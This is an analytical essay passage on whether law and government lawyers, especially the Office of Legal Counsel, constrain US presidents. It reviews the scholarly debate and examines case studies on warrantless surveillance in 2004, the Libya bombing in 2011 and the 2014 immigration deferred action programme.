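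The benefits must also be large enough to matter to the particular president. Leiter Reports' *Trump is the Holmesian “Bad Man” on steroids* (2025), a post on a legal philosopher's blog, describes Trump as someone who will break the law whenever a penalty is unlikely or the gain outweighs it. Its example is his closure of the US Agency for International Development, which Congress had funded. Pildes's argument gives little reason to expect such a president to obey the law unless somebody else is willing to impose the penalty.

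Prakash, who co-wrote the Virginia review, has since warned of a culture of presidential lawlessness but still maintains that the Constitution meaningfully constrains the president. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) objects that a constitution cannot constrain anyone by itself, so the constraint has to come from the president or from an outside institution. The president's lawyers do not fit neatly into either category, because they have their own judgement but work for him. They can appeal to his respect for the law or warn him about what outsiders will do.

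Outsiders may not care about illegality itself. Schauer (2007), in *Ambivalence about the Law*, doubted that Americans punish officials very much for breaking the law as such. People condemn Nixon for breaking the law, but they would probably condemn him for stealing his opponents' documents and turning the tax authorities on his critics even if both had been legal. Few people seem to mind when officials break the law for ends they approve of. Examples include Clinton's war in Kosovo, which probably violated international law, and the San Francisco mayor's decision to marry same-sex couples in defiance of state law.

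Presidents are a good test because they face no formal personal penalty for violating the Constitution, whereas the victim of an illegal search can sue the police officer. If presidents obey anyway, they are not doing so for fear of such a penalty. Schauer's own material includes a partial counterexample. In 2006 Senator Russell Feingold proposed to censure Bush for authorising surveillance without the warrants the statute required, and Schauer observes that members of Congress do not try to censure presidents for disastrous decisions that are legal. Illegality mattered to Feingold's proposal, but Congress never adopted it.

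The ideal test would compare public reactions to two similar policies, one legal and one not. Mortenson suggests that government surveillance comes close to providing such a pair. In 2013, the public reacted more mildly to revelations about the National Security Agency's mass collection of data, which seemed more plausibly legal, than it had to Bush's programme. But party loyalty could also explain the difference. In Pew Research Center polls, Democratic approval of the surveillance rose from 37% under Bush to 64% under Obama, while Republican approval fell from 75% to 52%. Mortenson admits that concern for legality is hard to separate from party loyalty. Schauer's doubt therefore remains, at least for ordinary voters.

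### The people who staff the government

Officials within the executive branch, as well as voters, can impose consequences on a president who acts illegally. Mortenson objects that "the executive" is a large number of people with different aims, many of whom worry about what the law requires, rather than one person deciding alone whether to obey. Goldsmith, who reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Posner and Vermeule, says that more than a hundred officials typically weigh in before a covert operation goes ahead, and that about ten or more of them are lawyers.

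Some officials refuse a president's orders because they fear investigations, legal bills and ruined careers, and others refuse on principle. In 1973 Nixon's attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, refused to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. Their refusals delayed the dismissal and damaged Nixon's reputation, but he found another official who would carry it out.

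Mortenson's best example is the CIA's response to the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. The agency stopped its harsh interrogations and would not resume them without new legal assurances, although the White House wanted the programme to continue. Electoral pressure cannot easily explain this, because the agency was acting against the president's wishes. The officials may have been protecting themselves rather than honouring the law, but they were protecting themselves from legal risk.

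Huq thinks that Posner and Vermeule miss such cases because their model assumes that officials care about policy and never about whether a policy is lawful. Anyone who starts from that assumption will find that politics matters more than law, whatever happened. He thinks officials do care about legality, citing their oaths, the established procedures for legal debate inside the executive branch, and the Bush administration's insistence, even when this worked against it, that its most controversial actions were legal. He admits that much of the evidence comes from insiders and is impressionistic.

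The Bush administration's insistence also shows how having to argue in legal terms might constrain a president. Posner and Vermeule dismiss legal argument as "just another move in the bargaining game." Huq replies that a president gets his powers from the same Constitution that limits them, so he cannot openly reject the limits without undermining his own authority. He has to claim that he is obeying the law, and judges, members of Congress and his own officials can dispute his interpretation of it.

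How much the need for a legal justification restrains a president depends on whether the public can recognise a bad argument, as Huq accepts, and whether it will act on it. A president whose supporters accept any legal theory loses almost no support by offering a poor one. The public also has to see the argument, and it cannot see the confidential opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Inside the executive branch, the lawyers who write an opinion may be the only people able to call its reasoning weak.

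### Which disputes are about facts?

Some of these disagreements are about what happened or why, such as whether court rulings caused detainees' releases and whether voters punish presidents for acting illegally. Better evidence could in principle settle these questions, although much of the evidence is secret.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as law. If a president backs down because members of Congress attack him for breaking a statute, Posner and Vermeule would attribute this to politics, while Bradley and Morrison would count it as legal constraint. The two sides could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether law constrained him. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge in passing that breaking a very specific statute may hurt a president politically. Mortenson argues that this concession reduces their radical claim to a choice of words.

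Whether a constraint is called legal or political matters less than what it depends on. Huq argues that law and politics usually work together, and he fears that this cooperation is becoming rarer and more fragile. A statute gives a president's opponents a rule to point to, and perhaps a court to enforce it in, but somebody has to want to use it. If so, legal limits should weaken when the president's party controls Congress.

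Posner later narrowed the dispute in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, a blog post from early in the Trump era, where he called it a caricature to read the book as saying that the president has unlimited power. He and Vermeule had argued that a picture of government in which the president and the agencies make most policy is more accurate than one in which Congress leads. Congress could still take back the powers it had delegated, and their claim that presidents gain freedom in emergencies would make no sense if presidents were already completely free.

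This weaker thesis is hard to dispute, and Mortenson says he would have had trouble disagreeing with something like it. But Posner and Vermeule also wrote in the book that law "cannot hope to constrain the modern executive," and Posner concedes that the title and some passages may have misled readers. The weaker thesis also implies much less about legal advice, since a president can dominate policymaking and still drop particular plans because his lawyers tell him they are illegal.

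### Is a strong executive acceptable?

Posner and Vermeule are untroubled by the weak legal constraints they describe. They think modern government needs an executive that can act, that economic and technological change has made its dominance more or less inevitable, and that public opinion will prevent the worst abuses. They call excessive fear of dictatorship "tyrannophobia." To test whether such fear protects freedom, they compared surveys of public anxiety about executive power with measures of political liberty in 22 countries, and found no statistically significant relationship. This is weak evidence against a protective effect, because a sample that small could easily miss one.

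Posner held to this view when Trump came to power. He wrote that people do not always get the president or Congress they want, and that he still preferred action to gridlock, partly because gridlock eventually leads to bad action. He expected that if Trump's presidency turned out like Nixon's, Congress would pass new statutes to restrain presidents, and that these would erode as the statutes of the 1970s had.

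One obvious objection is that what most people want can be unjust, as the internment of Japanese Americans was. Mortenson objects instead that law restrains presidents largely because officials and citizens believe it should, so scholars who keep telling them it doesn't may help make that true. Posner and Vermeule are open to this charge because they describe themselves as midwives to a new order and say they want to make executive government popular. A dangerous claim can still be true, and scholars should not hide a true finding because officials might misuse it. But Mortenson's point is a reason not to call the decline of legal limits inevitable, since that decline depends partly on what judges, legislators and government lawyers come to believe about their power to say no.

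## Do the president's lawyers only ratify what he wants?

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010) that modern politics makes lawless presidents more likely, and that OLC and the White House counsel have every incentive to approve what such a president wants. He proposed putting a tribunal above both.

*Lost Inside the Beltway* (Ackerman 2011) reports that until Jimmy Carter's presidency, only the head of OLC and one deputy were political appointees, and long-serving government lawyers filled the other posts. Since then, political appointees have generally held all the leading positions. Most of the staff are young lawyers who leave after two or three years, and usually only two or three senior career lawyers have been there long enough to remember how the office treated earlier presidents.

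White House lawyers can also press OLC by telephone, without sending the written analysis it expects from agencies. Elena Kagan, who worked in the counsel's office under Clinton, and Walter Dellinger, who then led OLC, both recalled long calls in which she tried to change his mind. Ackerman worries that nothing would stop a more aggressive White House lawyer from doing the same.

If OLC still refuses, the president can ask his own counsel, whose office has grown large enough to do the work. It had five lawyers in 1979, when OLC had about 25. The number in the counsel's office reached the low forties during Clinton's impeachment, fell to 14 by 2005 and stood at 37 in 2010. Ackerman estimated that 24 of those 37 were free to give the president serious legal advice, the same number of lawyers as OLC had.

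Ackerman gives several examples of White House lawyers going around OLC. During the Iran hostage crisis, Carter asked his counsel, Lloyd Cutler, whether the War Powers Resolution required him to consult Congress before a secret rescue mission. Nobody asked OLC, although it had recently written at length on war powers and there were four days to do so. Under George H.W. Bush, White House lawyers chose not to ask OLC whether the president could veto single items in a spending bill, because they expected an answer they wouldn't like. Ackerman sees OLC's stance on the veto as a sign of its independence, but he thinks the decision not to ask shows how easily the White House can silence it.

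### Accidents or a pattern?

Trevor Morrison, Bradley's co-author on the definition of constraint, who had worked in Obama's counsel's office, criticized Ackerman in *Constitutional Alarmism* (2011). He agreed that OLC's opinions approving harsh interrogation were a low point, but blamed them on a mixture of politics, ideology and psychology from which no structure could fully protect an office. He thought the existing system was basically sound because OLC's lawyers normally follow its precedents and its career lawyers pass on its traditions.

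Morrison also argued that OLC has a reputation to protect. If it says yes too readily, its approval stops reassuring anyone and the White House loses a reason to ask for it. A president who goes around the office gives up that reassurance. Ackerman accepted that OLC's reputation is better than the White House counsel's, but he thought a president loses little by going around OLC, because very few Americans have heard of it.

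Ackerman raises a more serious objection to the argument from tradition. Morrison accepts that a president may favour some approaches to interpreting the Constitution over others, and that this can make an otherwise unlawful policy lawful. Under OLC's guidelines, its lawyers should also reflect the views of the president in office. A president with an extreme theory of his own powers could cite both when he tells OLC to adopt it. The same traditions that Morrison expects to help lawyers resist the president would then require them to go along. This objection matters less when a statute is clear and nobody claims that the Constitution overrides it.

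Morrison complained that Ackerman had not surveyed OLC's opinions and had generalised from a few scandals. Ackerman replied that his method was something like a bank stress test, in which regulators ask how a bank would fare in a crisis and pay little attention to its ordinary years. That is a fair way to study whether OLC would hold up under pressure, but it should include the crises in which OLC did hold up. Ackerman lists some occasions when OLC stood firm, but he builds his case mostly on its failures.

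Ackerman's explanation for the failures is also open to doubt. Morrison pointed out that attorneys general had given way to presidents during the Civil War and before the Second World War, long before Carter changed OLC's staffing. Ackerman answers that such pressure used to come only in extreme circumstances and is now part of ordinary politics. Still, the older cases suggest that restoring career lawyers to OLC's senior posts would not be enough to prevent such failures.

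Morrison wanted OLC to publish more of its opinions, and sooner, so that outside lawyers would criticise the weak ones and OLC's lawyers, who need jobs afterwards, would write more carefully. The war in Libya was an early test. On 1 April 2011, OLC signed an opinion saying that Obama could bomb the country without Congress's approval, and published it within a week. Michael Glennon, a former lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called it "not an opinion at all but a brief." But Jack Goldsmith, who had once led OLC, had already accepted its basic premises.

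Ackerman thinks such disputes will usually go this way. Many of the people who write about OLC's opinions used to work there and share its generally favourable view of presidential power. The reaction will therefore be mixed, which does not hurt a lawyer's career. A 2011 post on Balkinization, a constitutional law blog, listed Libya with Watergate, Iran-Contra and the interrogation opinions, and asked how many accidents it would take to show that the institutions were at fault.

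### Why a president would want a lawyer who can refuse

Eric Posner, who had joined Vermeule in arguing that law barely binds presidents, rejects both Ackerman's view and the view that OLC holds presidents back. In *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, he starts from the fact that a president can ignore OLC. He argues that its lawyers can only tell the president how Congress, the courts and others are likely to react. If the president then holds back, he does so because of the reaction he expects, which OLC has only told him about.

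OLC matters more when the president publishes its advice. Suppose he has ten surveillance plans, seven barely lawful and three barely unlawful. Congress cannot tell which are which, so it resists all ten. If Congress trusts OLC and OLC approves the seven, Congress stops resisting those and fights harder against the other three, but the president still gains more than he loses. Posner concludes that OLC "enables rather than constrains", because presidents use it only when they expect it to help them on average.

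Morrison's argument about reputation has the same premise. OLC's approval of the seven plans helps the president only because it was willing to refuse the three. If he then drops any of the three because a public refusal has made it too damaging to pursue, OLC has constrained him in that decision by Bradley and Morrison's low bar, even though it has increased his power overall. Posner accepts that a president may hold back for this reason, so his claim that OLC can never be a constraint is too strong.

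Posner compares OLC to contract law. People can borrow money because a court will make them repay it, so he thinks it odd to say that contract law constrains them. But a borrower is plainly constrained when the payment falls due. OLC is also in a weaker position than a lender, because it cannot go to court. A president can benefit from the trust OLC earned by refusing his predecessors, then ignore OLC when it refuses him. Posner thinks presidents in that position usually put short-term politics first.

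A president can also hear OLC's advice privately and ask for it in writing only if he likes it. This can keep OLC's refusals from hurting him, but it doesn't always work. When no opinion appears, members of Congress who are used to seeing one may suspect that OLC objected.

The record on war fits Ackerman's suspicion fairly well. Posner follows OLC's reasons for letting presidents send forces abroad without Congress's consent:

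- **Somalia, 1992:** the president may send troops to protect Americans and their property.
- **Haiti, 1994:** the legitimate government consented, the risk of sustained conflict was negligible, and the deployment accorded with a spending bill. By its terms, the bill authorised nothing.
- **Bosnia, 1995:** the risk was no longer negligible, but the parties had consented.
- **Serbia, 1999:** nobody could claim consent or a negligible risk, so OLC relied on a spending law that Congress had passed after the bombing began. The War Powers Resolution says that spending laws do not count as authorisation.

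As each justification became unavailable, OLC found another. Posner nevertheless asks why a rubber stamp would have taken such trouble to keep each one narrow, and suggests that OLC was protecting its credibility. According to press reports he cites, OLC finally refused in 2011, when it would not advise that the fighting in Libya complied with the War Powers Resolution. Obama relied on his White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser instead. The refusal counts against the rubber-stamp theory, but Obama responded as Ackerman had said a president would.

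This list includes only operations that went ahead. If OLC's lawyers ever talked a president out of an intervention, it would not be there.

### What the published opinions show

Morrison counted opinions, and Posner reports that 79% of the written opinions in the study approved the president's position, 8% gave a mixed answer and 13% disapproved. Ackerman and Morrison agree that the 13% figure is unreliable, but disagree about whether it is too high or too low.

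Morrison thinks the share of published OLC opinions that say no is too low a measure of how often OLC refuses, because OLC usually gives unwelcome advice orally and the plan may be dropped without a written opinion. Ackerman thinks the share is too high, because it leaves out unpublished opinions, many of them on national security, where he expects OLC to be most deferential. He also doubts that an informal no would stop a plan the president really wanted, since the White House would press for written approval or take the question elsewhere.

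Counting unpublished advice could lower or raise the refusal rate considerably. In a hypothetical set of 100 published opinions, 13 are refusals. Adding 100 secret opinions with 3 refusals would lower the rate from 13% to 8%. Adding 30 oral refusals that never became opinions would instead raise it to 33%. Nobody outside the government knows which adjustment is closer to the truth. Even the correct rate would not measure how many unlawful plans officials abandoned before asking the lawyers, as the earlier example of two legal offices showed.

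A refusal may also matter less than it seems. Posner points out that a president whose advisers disagree may not care which side wins, and may welcome a legal answer that settles the argument. He found only four documented, unclassified cases in which OLC had said no to the executive on national security, and in two of them, on interrogation and electronic surveillance, it had first said yes. Former OLC officials say presidents obeyed other refusals that are still classified. Posner does not doubt their sincerity, but he cannot check their claims or know whether they knew all the facts.

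Morrison also examined how often OLC departs from its own precedents. OLC overruled or substantially modified an earlier opinion in a little more than 5% of the opinions in his sample. This low rate may overstate how closely OLC follows precedent, because many legal questions probably have no inconvenient precedent. If only one opinion in four faced one, OLC would have set it aside in more than 20% of those cases. Ackerman concludes that OLC's lawyers cannot credibly claim that precedent binds them when the White House wants a change.

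Departing from precedent does not always mean giving in to the president, though. When OLC withdrew its early opinions on interrogation, it abandoned precedents that had favoured him. The 5% figure would be more informative if departures that gave presidents more power were counted separately from those that gave them less.

*The Partiality Norm*, a Cornell Law Review note by Adoree Kim, found that OLC approved the vast majority of presidents' proposals but only half of agencies'. The gap persisted in and out of national crises, and Kim found that neither the president's broader authority over foreign affairs nor the agencies' narrower statutory powers explained it.

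At least part of the gap can be explained without favouritism. OLC settles disputes between agencies, and when two agencies take opposite positions, it has to rule against one of them. Also, if White House lawyers learn by telephone that OLC will refuse, they can withdraw the question, which would raise the president's approval rate.

Kim's comparison with the courts is harder to explain away. Courts overturned challenged presidential actions at a much higher rate than challenged agency actions. If White House lawyers had quietly withdrawn the worst plans, the remaining ones should have done better in court, not worse. However, people may sue only over a president's most doubtful actions, and the comparison does not cover secret programmes or wars that courts never review. The evidence supports Kim's limited conclusion that OLC may be systematically deferential to the president.

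### What officials say about their lawyers

Asking officials about the advice they received can, in principle, reveal plans that never appear in a legal opinion. *Lawyering the Presidency* (Pearlstein 2022) surveyed more than three dozen former senior national security officials, from cabinet secretaries to senior directors on the National Security Council staff, who had served between 2001 and 2017. They answered anonymously about decisions on the use of force. Most earlier research had relied on the government's lawyers, who know how they gave advice but not necessarily why anyone followed it.

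Officials of both parties felt a strong obligation to involve lawyers. One official said you were "never" in the White House Situation Room without a lawyer. Lawyers sometimes surprised the officials with their advice and sometimes told them no. Pearlstein concludes that scholars may have underestimated how much lawyers can influence decisions.

But the lawyers' influence can also encourage action. Officials who are uneasy about an air strike, for example, might prefer to leave the decision to Congress. If their lawyers say that the president can act alone, the officials lose a respectable reason for delay. Pearlstein found that permission can have this effect even when the lawyers do not intend it. Research that looks only for refusals will miss this effect.

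The survey has limits. Officials may like to think they listened to lawyers, and their answers cannot establish what they would have done without legal advice. No president took part. The respondents had served under Bush and Obama, so their habits may be a poor guide to administrations that treat lawyers differently.

Oona Hathaway's *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* (2021) draws on historical research and interviews with former national security lawyers from several administrations. Pearlstein values such lawyers' accounts but considers them unavoidably self-interested. They can reveal an objection that was never written down, and old records can sometimes confirm when a lawyer made it. The accounts are weaker evidence of why the policymaker gave way, because the lawyer may not know.

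### Opinions as weapons against Congress

A lawyer who occasionally refuses a president may still strengthen him against Congress. *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel* (Berman 2021) makes this argument about disputes in which the executive branch withholds information that congressional committees demand. An OLC opinion on the separation of powers gives the executive branch an official legal reason to refuse. Its officials treat the opinion as binding, although Congress had no say in it. Unless a court intervenes, the executive branch has in effect written the law that governs the dispute, and it can cite that law again in the next one.

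Owens (2021), in *Thwarting the Separation of Powers in Interbranch Information Disputes*, writes that the executive branch long relied on OLC's advice to protect the president's interests while also accommodating those of Congress. Under the first Trump administration, Owens argues, OLC hardened its position, and the administration used its advice to deny Congress information. Congressional Republicans' cooperation also helped the administration do this. A united Congress could have retaliated, for example by withholding funding.

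A 2026 OLC opinion goes further by raising constitutional objections to a statute, the Presidential Records Act, which governs a president's records. Point of Order's *OLC’s Attack on the Presidential Records Act is Not Worth a Fig Leaf* (2026) argues that these objections closely resemble Richard Nixon's objections to an earlier law covering his own records. The Supreme Court rejected Nixon's arguments in 1977. If that reading is right, OLC gave the president a position that the courts had already rejected.

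Counts of approvals and refusals do not measure this kind of power well. A single opinion that lets officials resist congressional investigators can protect many later decisions from scrutiny but counts as only one approval.

### Advice without an opinion

Formal opinions have also become a smaller part of how presidents get legal advice. *The Law Presidents Make* (Renan 2017) describes a shift to "porous legalism", in which lawyers from several offices work out a legal position with policymakers and political leaders. OLC, where Renan had worked, usually takes part but no longer decides the position.

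She attributes the change to what presidents need. After Watergate, Carter and his attorney general, Griffin Bell, wanted to restore public trust in the presidency. They let OLC issue formal opinions through a relatively apolitical process, and accepted losing on some questions in return for greater credibility overall. In Ackerman's account, OLC became politicised during the same presidency. The two accounts are compatible, since Carter could have given OLC's opinions more authority while giving political appointees more of its senior posts.

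The bargain later became less attractive to presidents. They came to rely more on agencies' existing powers to make policy, so they wanted more control over each legal question. The opinions that OLC wrote after September 11 damaged its reputation, which made its approval less valuable. Congress and the courts tried to force the release of opinions, which made requesting one riskier. National security questions also came to require technical knowledge that other agencies' lawyers had and OLC lacked.

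Renan argues that internal legal review was never an external check and that presidents have always shaped it for their own purposes. Ackerman and Morrison might both resist this conclusion. Carter's OLC could refuse him because he wanted an office whose refusals people would believe. On this view, the useful question is whether the arrangements survive when a president no longer benefits from them, and the decline of formal opinions suggests that they often do not.

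Spreading legal advice across several offices makes it easier for a president to shop for a favourable answer, though the advice is not necessarily worse, since an expert at the Pentagon or the State Department may know the relevant law better than anyone at OLC. Pearlstein notes that former government lawyers of the same party disagree about what they owed the president. Some say they should give him their best view of the law, while others, including Obama's former counsel Robert Bauer, would offer him any interpretation that is "legally available". Under the looser standard, a president who can consult several legal offices needs only one of them to find his position legally available.

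The shift also weakens the evidence from published opinions. If the most contentious questions now go to informal groups, OLC's written opinions increasingly cover questions the White House cares less about. OLC's refusal rate could then rise even if the president's lawyers as a whole refused him less often.

### Would a different office refuse more often?

Ackerman would keep OLC and a smaller White House counsel's office as advisers, but make them defend their opinions before a Supreme Executive Tribunal. It would have nine judges, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to Lawfare's *Trevor Morrison on Bruce Ackerman*. White House lawyers could not telephone the judges. OLC would submit written briefs and argue in person, and the tribunal would also hear Congress's side if enough legislators believed the president was violating a statute.

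Morrison objected that the tribunal would disrupt arrangements that mostly work, and he questioned whether Congress could give it the power to bind the president. Ackerman replied that the president could still defy the tribunal, but at some risk, because officials who normally expect immunity when they follow his orders could no longer count on it. The tribunal would therefore constrain the president partly by making officials afraid to help him defy it.

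Neal Katyal, a law professor who later served in the Obama administration, suggested the smaller step of giving OLC's power to decide legal disputes to an official more independent than its current head. Posner rejects both ideas in national security matters. He argues that emergencies require powers nobody can define in advance, so an independent reviewer would either obstruct necessary action or make policy without the authority to do so. This objection is serious for the first days after an attack, but much weaker for reviews of a surveillance or detention programme that has run for years.

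Under Ackerman's design, the president's lawyers would at least face an opponent, which they don't when the White House requests advice by telephone or in writing. Its weakness is that presidents would nominate the judges, and a president would probably have to sign the statute creating it. In 2011 Ackerman saw only a small chance that Obama, who had taught constitutional law, would take up reform.

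Morrison's call for faster publication would be easier to adopt, but Renan's history supports Barron's worry that routine publication would discourage officials from asking for legal advice. A publication rule would therefore need to be paired with a rule on when officials must get advice in writing. Pearlstein argues that greater transparency and better legal analysis would not be enough, and that policymakers should also be taught more law. Officials who cannot judge a legal argument themselves would struggle to notice when a lawyer has approved something on weak grounds.

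## What has happened when lawyers told a president no?

Between 2004 and 2021, government lawyers told three presidents that they could not properly do something they or their staff wanted to do. The disputes were about secret surveillance, a war, immigration and an election the president had lost. Enough is known about each dispute to examine it using the four questions set out earlier.

These cases are not typical. The public knows about three of them because the quarrel was bad enough for insiders to talk. A president who accepts his lawyers' answer without a quarrel leaves much less evidence.

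### Surveillance without warrants, March 2004

On 4 October 2001, President Bush directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to begin a secret programme code-named STELLAR WIND. The agency intercepted the international calls and e-mails of suspected terrorists without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally requires. It also collected metadata (records of who contacts whom) for telephone calls and internet messages.

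Each authorisation of STELLAR WIND lasted 30 to 45 days. *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (Goldsmith, 2004) describes how officials renewed it. The director of central intelligence wrote a memo on the current threat, and he and the secretary of defence recommended renewal. OLC then checked that the threat still justified searches without warrants, the attorney general approved the authorisation "as to form and legality", and the president signed it.

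For the first year and a half, John Yoo, a deputy in OLC, was the only lawyer in the office whom the White House allowed to know about the programme, so nobody else there could check his reasoning. His first memo, written the day the programme began, assessed a hypothetical one. *Domestic Collection and Stellar Wind* (2016), from the national security blog emptywheel, points out that he did not examine an authorisation Bush had actually signed until four weeks later.

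Jack Goldsmith became head of OLC in October 2003. He and Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department lawyer, soon began to review the programme, apparently on their own initiative, according to Deputy Attorney General James Comey in *Written Questions to Former Deputy Attorney General James B. Comey* (Comey and Leahy 2007). By December Goldsmith was objecting to parts of it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft* identifies the internet metadata as his main concern. The NSA collected this data in bulk, on the theory that it did not legally "acquire" a record until an analyst picked it out to look at.

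The lawyers did not want to end the programme. A writer at the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy took Comey's later testimony to suggest that OLC had worked out limits within which the Justice Department would approve the programme, and that the existing version exceeded them.

The authorisation was due to expire on Thursday 11 March 2004. A week earlier, Comey spent an hour alone with Attorney General John Ashcroft and explained the problem, and they agreed on what to do. Within hours Ashcroft was in intensive care, and Comey became acting attorney general. On 9 March Comey told Vice President Dick Cheney, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and others that he would not certify the programme.

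Comey described the next evening in sworn testimony, published in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-495*. He was on his way home when he heard that Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, were going to the hospital. He feared that they would ask a very sick man to overrule him, so he raced there. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, told the agents at the hospital by phone not to let anyone remove Comey from the room.

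Gonzales came in carrying an envelope and asked for Ashcroft's approval. Ashcroft lifted his head from the pillow, set out his objections in strong terms, then said they didn't matter because he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left without acknowledging Comey.

Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, and Gonzales signed in the attorney general's place. Bush also declared, on his own constitutional authority, that this and all earlier authorisations were lawful. An attempt to approve parts of the programme retroactively did not satisfy the Justice Department's leaders, according to the History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*.

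Comey prepared to resign. He later named eight other officials he believed were also ready to resign, including Goldsmith, Philbin and Mueller. Ashcroft's chief of staff wanted them to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with them.

On the morning of 12 March, Bush saw Comey and Mueller separately and in private. KPBS (2007) reported that Comey told the Senate that Mueller then told him the president wanted the department to do "what the department thinks is right". The quotation is therefore third-hand, but the government did change the programme. The Washington Times (2007) described the decision as Bush overruling Gonzales.

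### What changed and what carried on

On 19 March Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk. The NSA had a week to stop and to block access to the records it already held, according to a timeline by the digital rights group EFF, which draws on a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general. In July the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance allowed the agency to resume collection. The lawyers' objection had interrupted the programme for less than four months, but it also led to the programme running under a court order instead of the president's authority alone.

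The rest of the programme continued. Bush did not order the NSA to suspend any part of it on 12 March while the lawyers worked out the changes. Comey recalled that it ran for several weeks without the department's certification. The Center for American Progress Action Fund, an advocacy group, noted at the time of his testimony that he had not made clear what authority the programme had in those weeks.

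In May, Goldsmith signed a new opinion that found the interception of calls and e-mails lawful. He reasoned that when Congress authorised force against those responsible for September 11, it also authorised surveillance of them. He added that if the surveillance statute did forbid the interceptions, it was unconstitutional as applied to wartime spying on the enemy. He approved interception only where there were reasonable grounds to believe one party belonged to al Qaeda or certain other terrorist groups.

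Bush's own appointees constrained him in March 2004, but they applied a view of the law that was generous to him. Many lawyers outside the government would have drawn the line somewhere else. Anyone who thinks the statute plainly required warrants would say the Justice Department's stand left most of the illegality in place.

### Why did Bush give way?

This case is a much better test than the debt ceiling in 2011, because Bush clearly wanted the programme and his own Justice Department objected unambiguously before he decided. He had been renewing the programme for more than two years, and on 11 March he went ahead despite the objection.

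The sequence suggests that legal advice alone did not stop Bush. He reauthorised the programme on Thursday, knowing that the Justice Department would not certify it, and gave way on Friday after learning that much of the department's leadership was about to leave. In an election year, any explanation for the departure of the attorney general, his deputy, the head of OLC and the director of the FBI would have invited questions about a secret programme. Bush wrote in his memoir that he had thought of how Richardson and Ruckelshaus left Nixon's Justice Department in 1973.

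But on Friday morning, besides facing the coming resignations, Bush heard the objection privately from Comey and Mueller. Until then, it had apparently reached him mainly through people who disagreed with it. He may have found the two men persuasive. He could also have inferred from their willingness to resign that the legal problem was worse than his staff had told him, in which case the threat worked partly as evidence about the law.

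Whatever Bush's motive, his changes closely followed the legal objection. He gave up the bulk internet collection, which the lawyers would not approve, and kept the interceptions they would approve. Voters had no say because they did not know the programme existed. The threatened resignations pressured him to change the programme, and the lawyers' view of the law determined what he had to change.

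### Bombing Libya after the sixtieth day

The War Powers Resolution gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not authorised. President Obama reported to Congress on 21 March 2011 that American forces had begun bombing Libya, so the time ran out on 20 May. OLC had already said he could start the operation without Congress's approval. He could continue it past 20 May without that approval only if the bombing no longer counted as hostilities.

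According to press reports, Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, agreed with Caroline Krass, OLC's acting head, that Obama had to end or scale back the operation unless Congress approved it. But Obama sided with Bauer, his White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and the bombing continued.

He did not have to overrule a formal OLC opinion, because the White House reportedly asked OLC for its view informally, alongside the views of other agencies' lawyers, and the office never issued the kind of written answer that the executive branch treats as controlling. Bradley and Morrison call the choice to ask informally apparently opportunistic, since the administration had relied on a written OLC opinion to defend the start of the same operation. The episode also illustrates the informal, many-sided process that Renan describes.

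Koh then defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He relied on a letter to Congress from 1975, in which lawyers for the State and Defense Departments had said that "hostilities" meant units of American forces actively exchanging fire with an enemy. The Libya operation involved a great deal of bombing but little or no fire in return. He stressed several features:

- American forces were playing a limited, supporting part in a NATO mission that the United Nations had authorised.
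- No Americans had been killed or wounded, and there was little danger that any would be.
- There were no ground troops and no real prospect of a wider war.
- The fighting fell well short of the full-scale engagements that had worried Congress in 1973.

If any of these had been different, Koh said, he might have reached a different conclusion.

Members of Congress complained loudly but did little. The House voted 265 to 148 against a resolution ordering the forces out within 15 days. On the same day, it passed a resolution opposing the use of ground troops, which Obama did not plan to send. A few weeks later, it voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation. The full Senate never voted. Ten House members sued, but a judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

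Of the four cases, this is the easiest to classify as a failure or a success. Lawyers in two of the offices best placed to answer the question reportedly told the president that he had to stop or cut back, and he did neither. He had strong reasons to continue, since withdrawing American aircraft in May could have damaged the coalition and saved the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi.

Bradley and Morrison suggest that Obama felt he needed a plausible defence. Their evidence is that the administration afterwards went to some trouble to produce a legal argument and exposed itself to criticism by publishing it. They also suggest that illegality would have hurt Obama more if the war had lasted longer, and that Koh's careful list of conditions may make the precedent harder to reuse.

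The second suggestion is convincing but can't be tested, because the war ended well for Obama in the short run. The first shows that requiring a plausible legal theory does little to constrain a president who has several legal offices. A week before the deadline, a newspaper had reported that Obama's lawyers were looking for a plausible theory for continuing, and with so many capable lawyers, one of them was likely to find one.

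The list of conditions mostly describes an operation that Obama had already chosen to keep small. It may stop a later president from citing Libya to defend a ground war, but it is less likely to stop one who also wants to bomb from a safe distance. Bradley and Morrison acknowledge that a weak legal argument can grow stronger over time if presidents act on it and nobody stops them. The lawyers who lost in 2011 may therefore have left their successors with a weaker case.

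### Half a yes on immigration, November 2014

In 2014 the Obama administration wanted to grant deferred action to large groups of people living in the country unlawfully. Deferred action is a decision by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) not to seek someone's removal for a set period. Recipients gain no legal status, but they can apply for permission to work.

The secretary of homeland security and the White House counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) about two versions of a deferred action programme. One was for parents of citizens and lawful permanent residents. The other was for parents of people who had received deferred action under DACA, a 2012 programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. OLC approved the first and rejected the second in *Prioritizing and Deferring Removal of Certain Aliens Unlawfully Present*, dated 19 November 2014.

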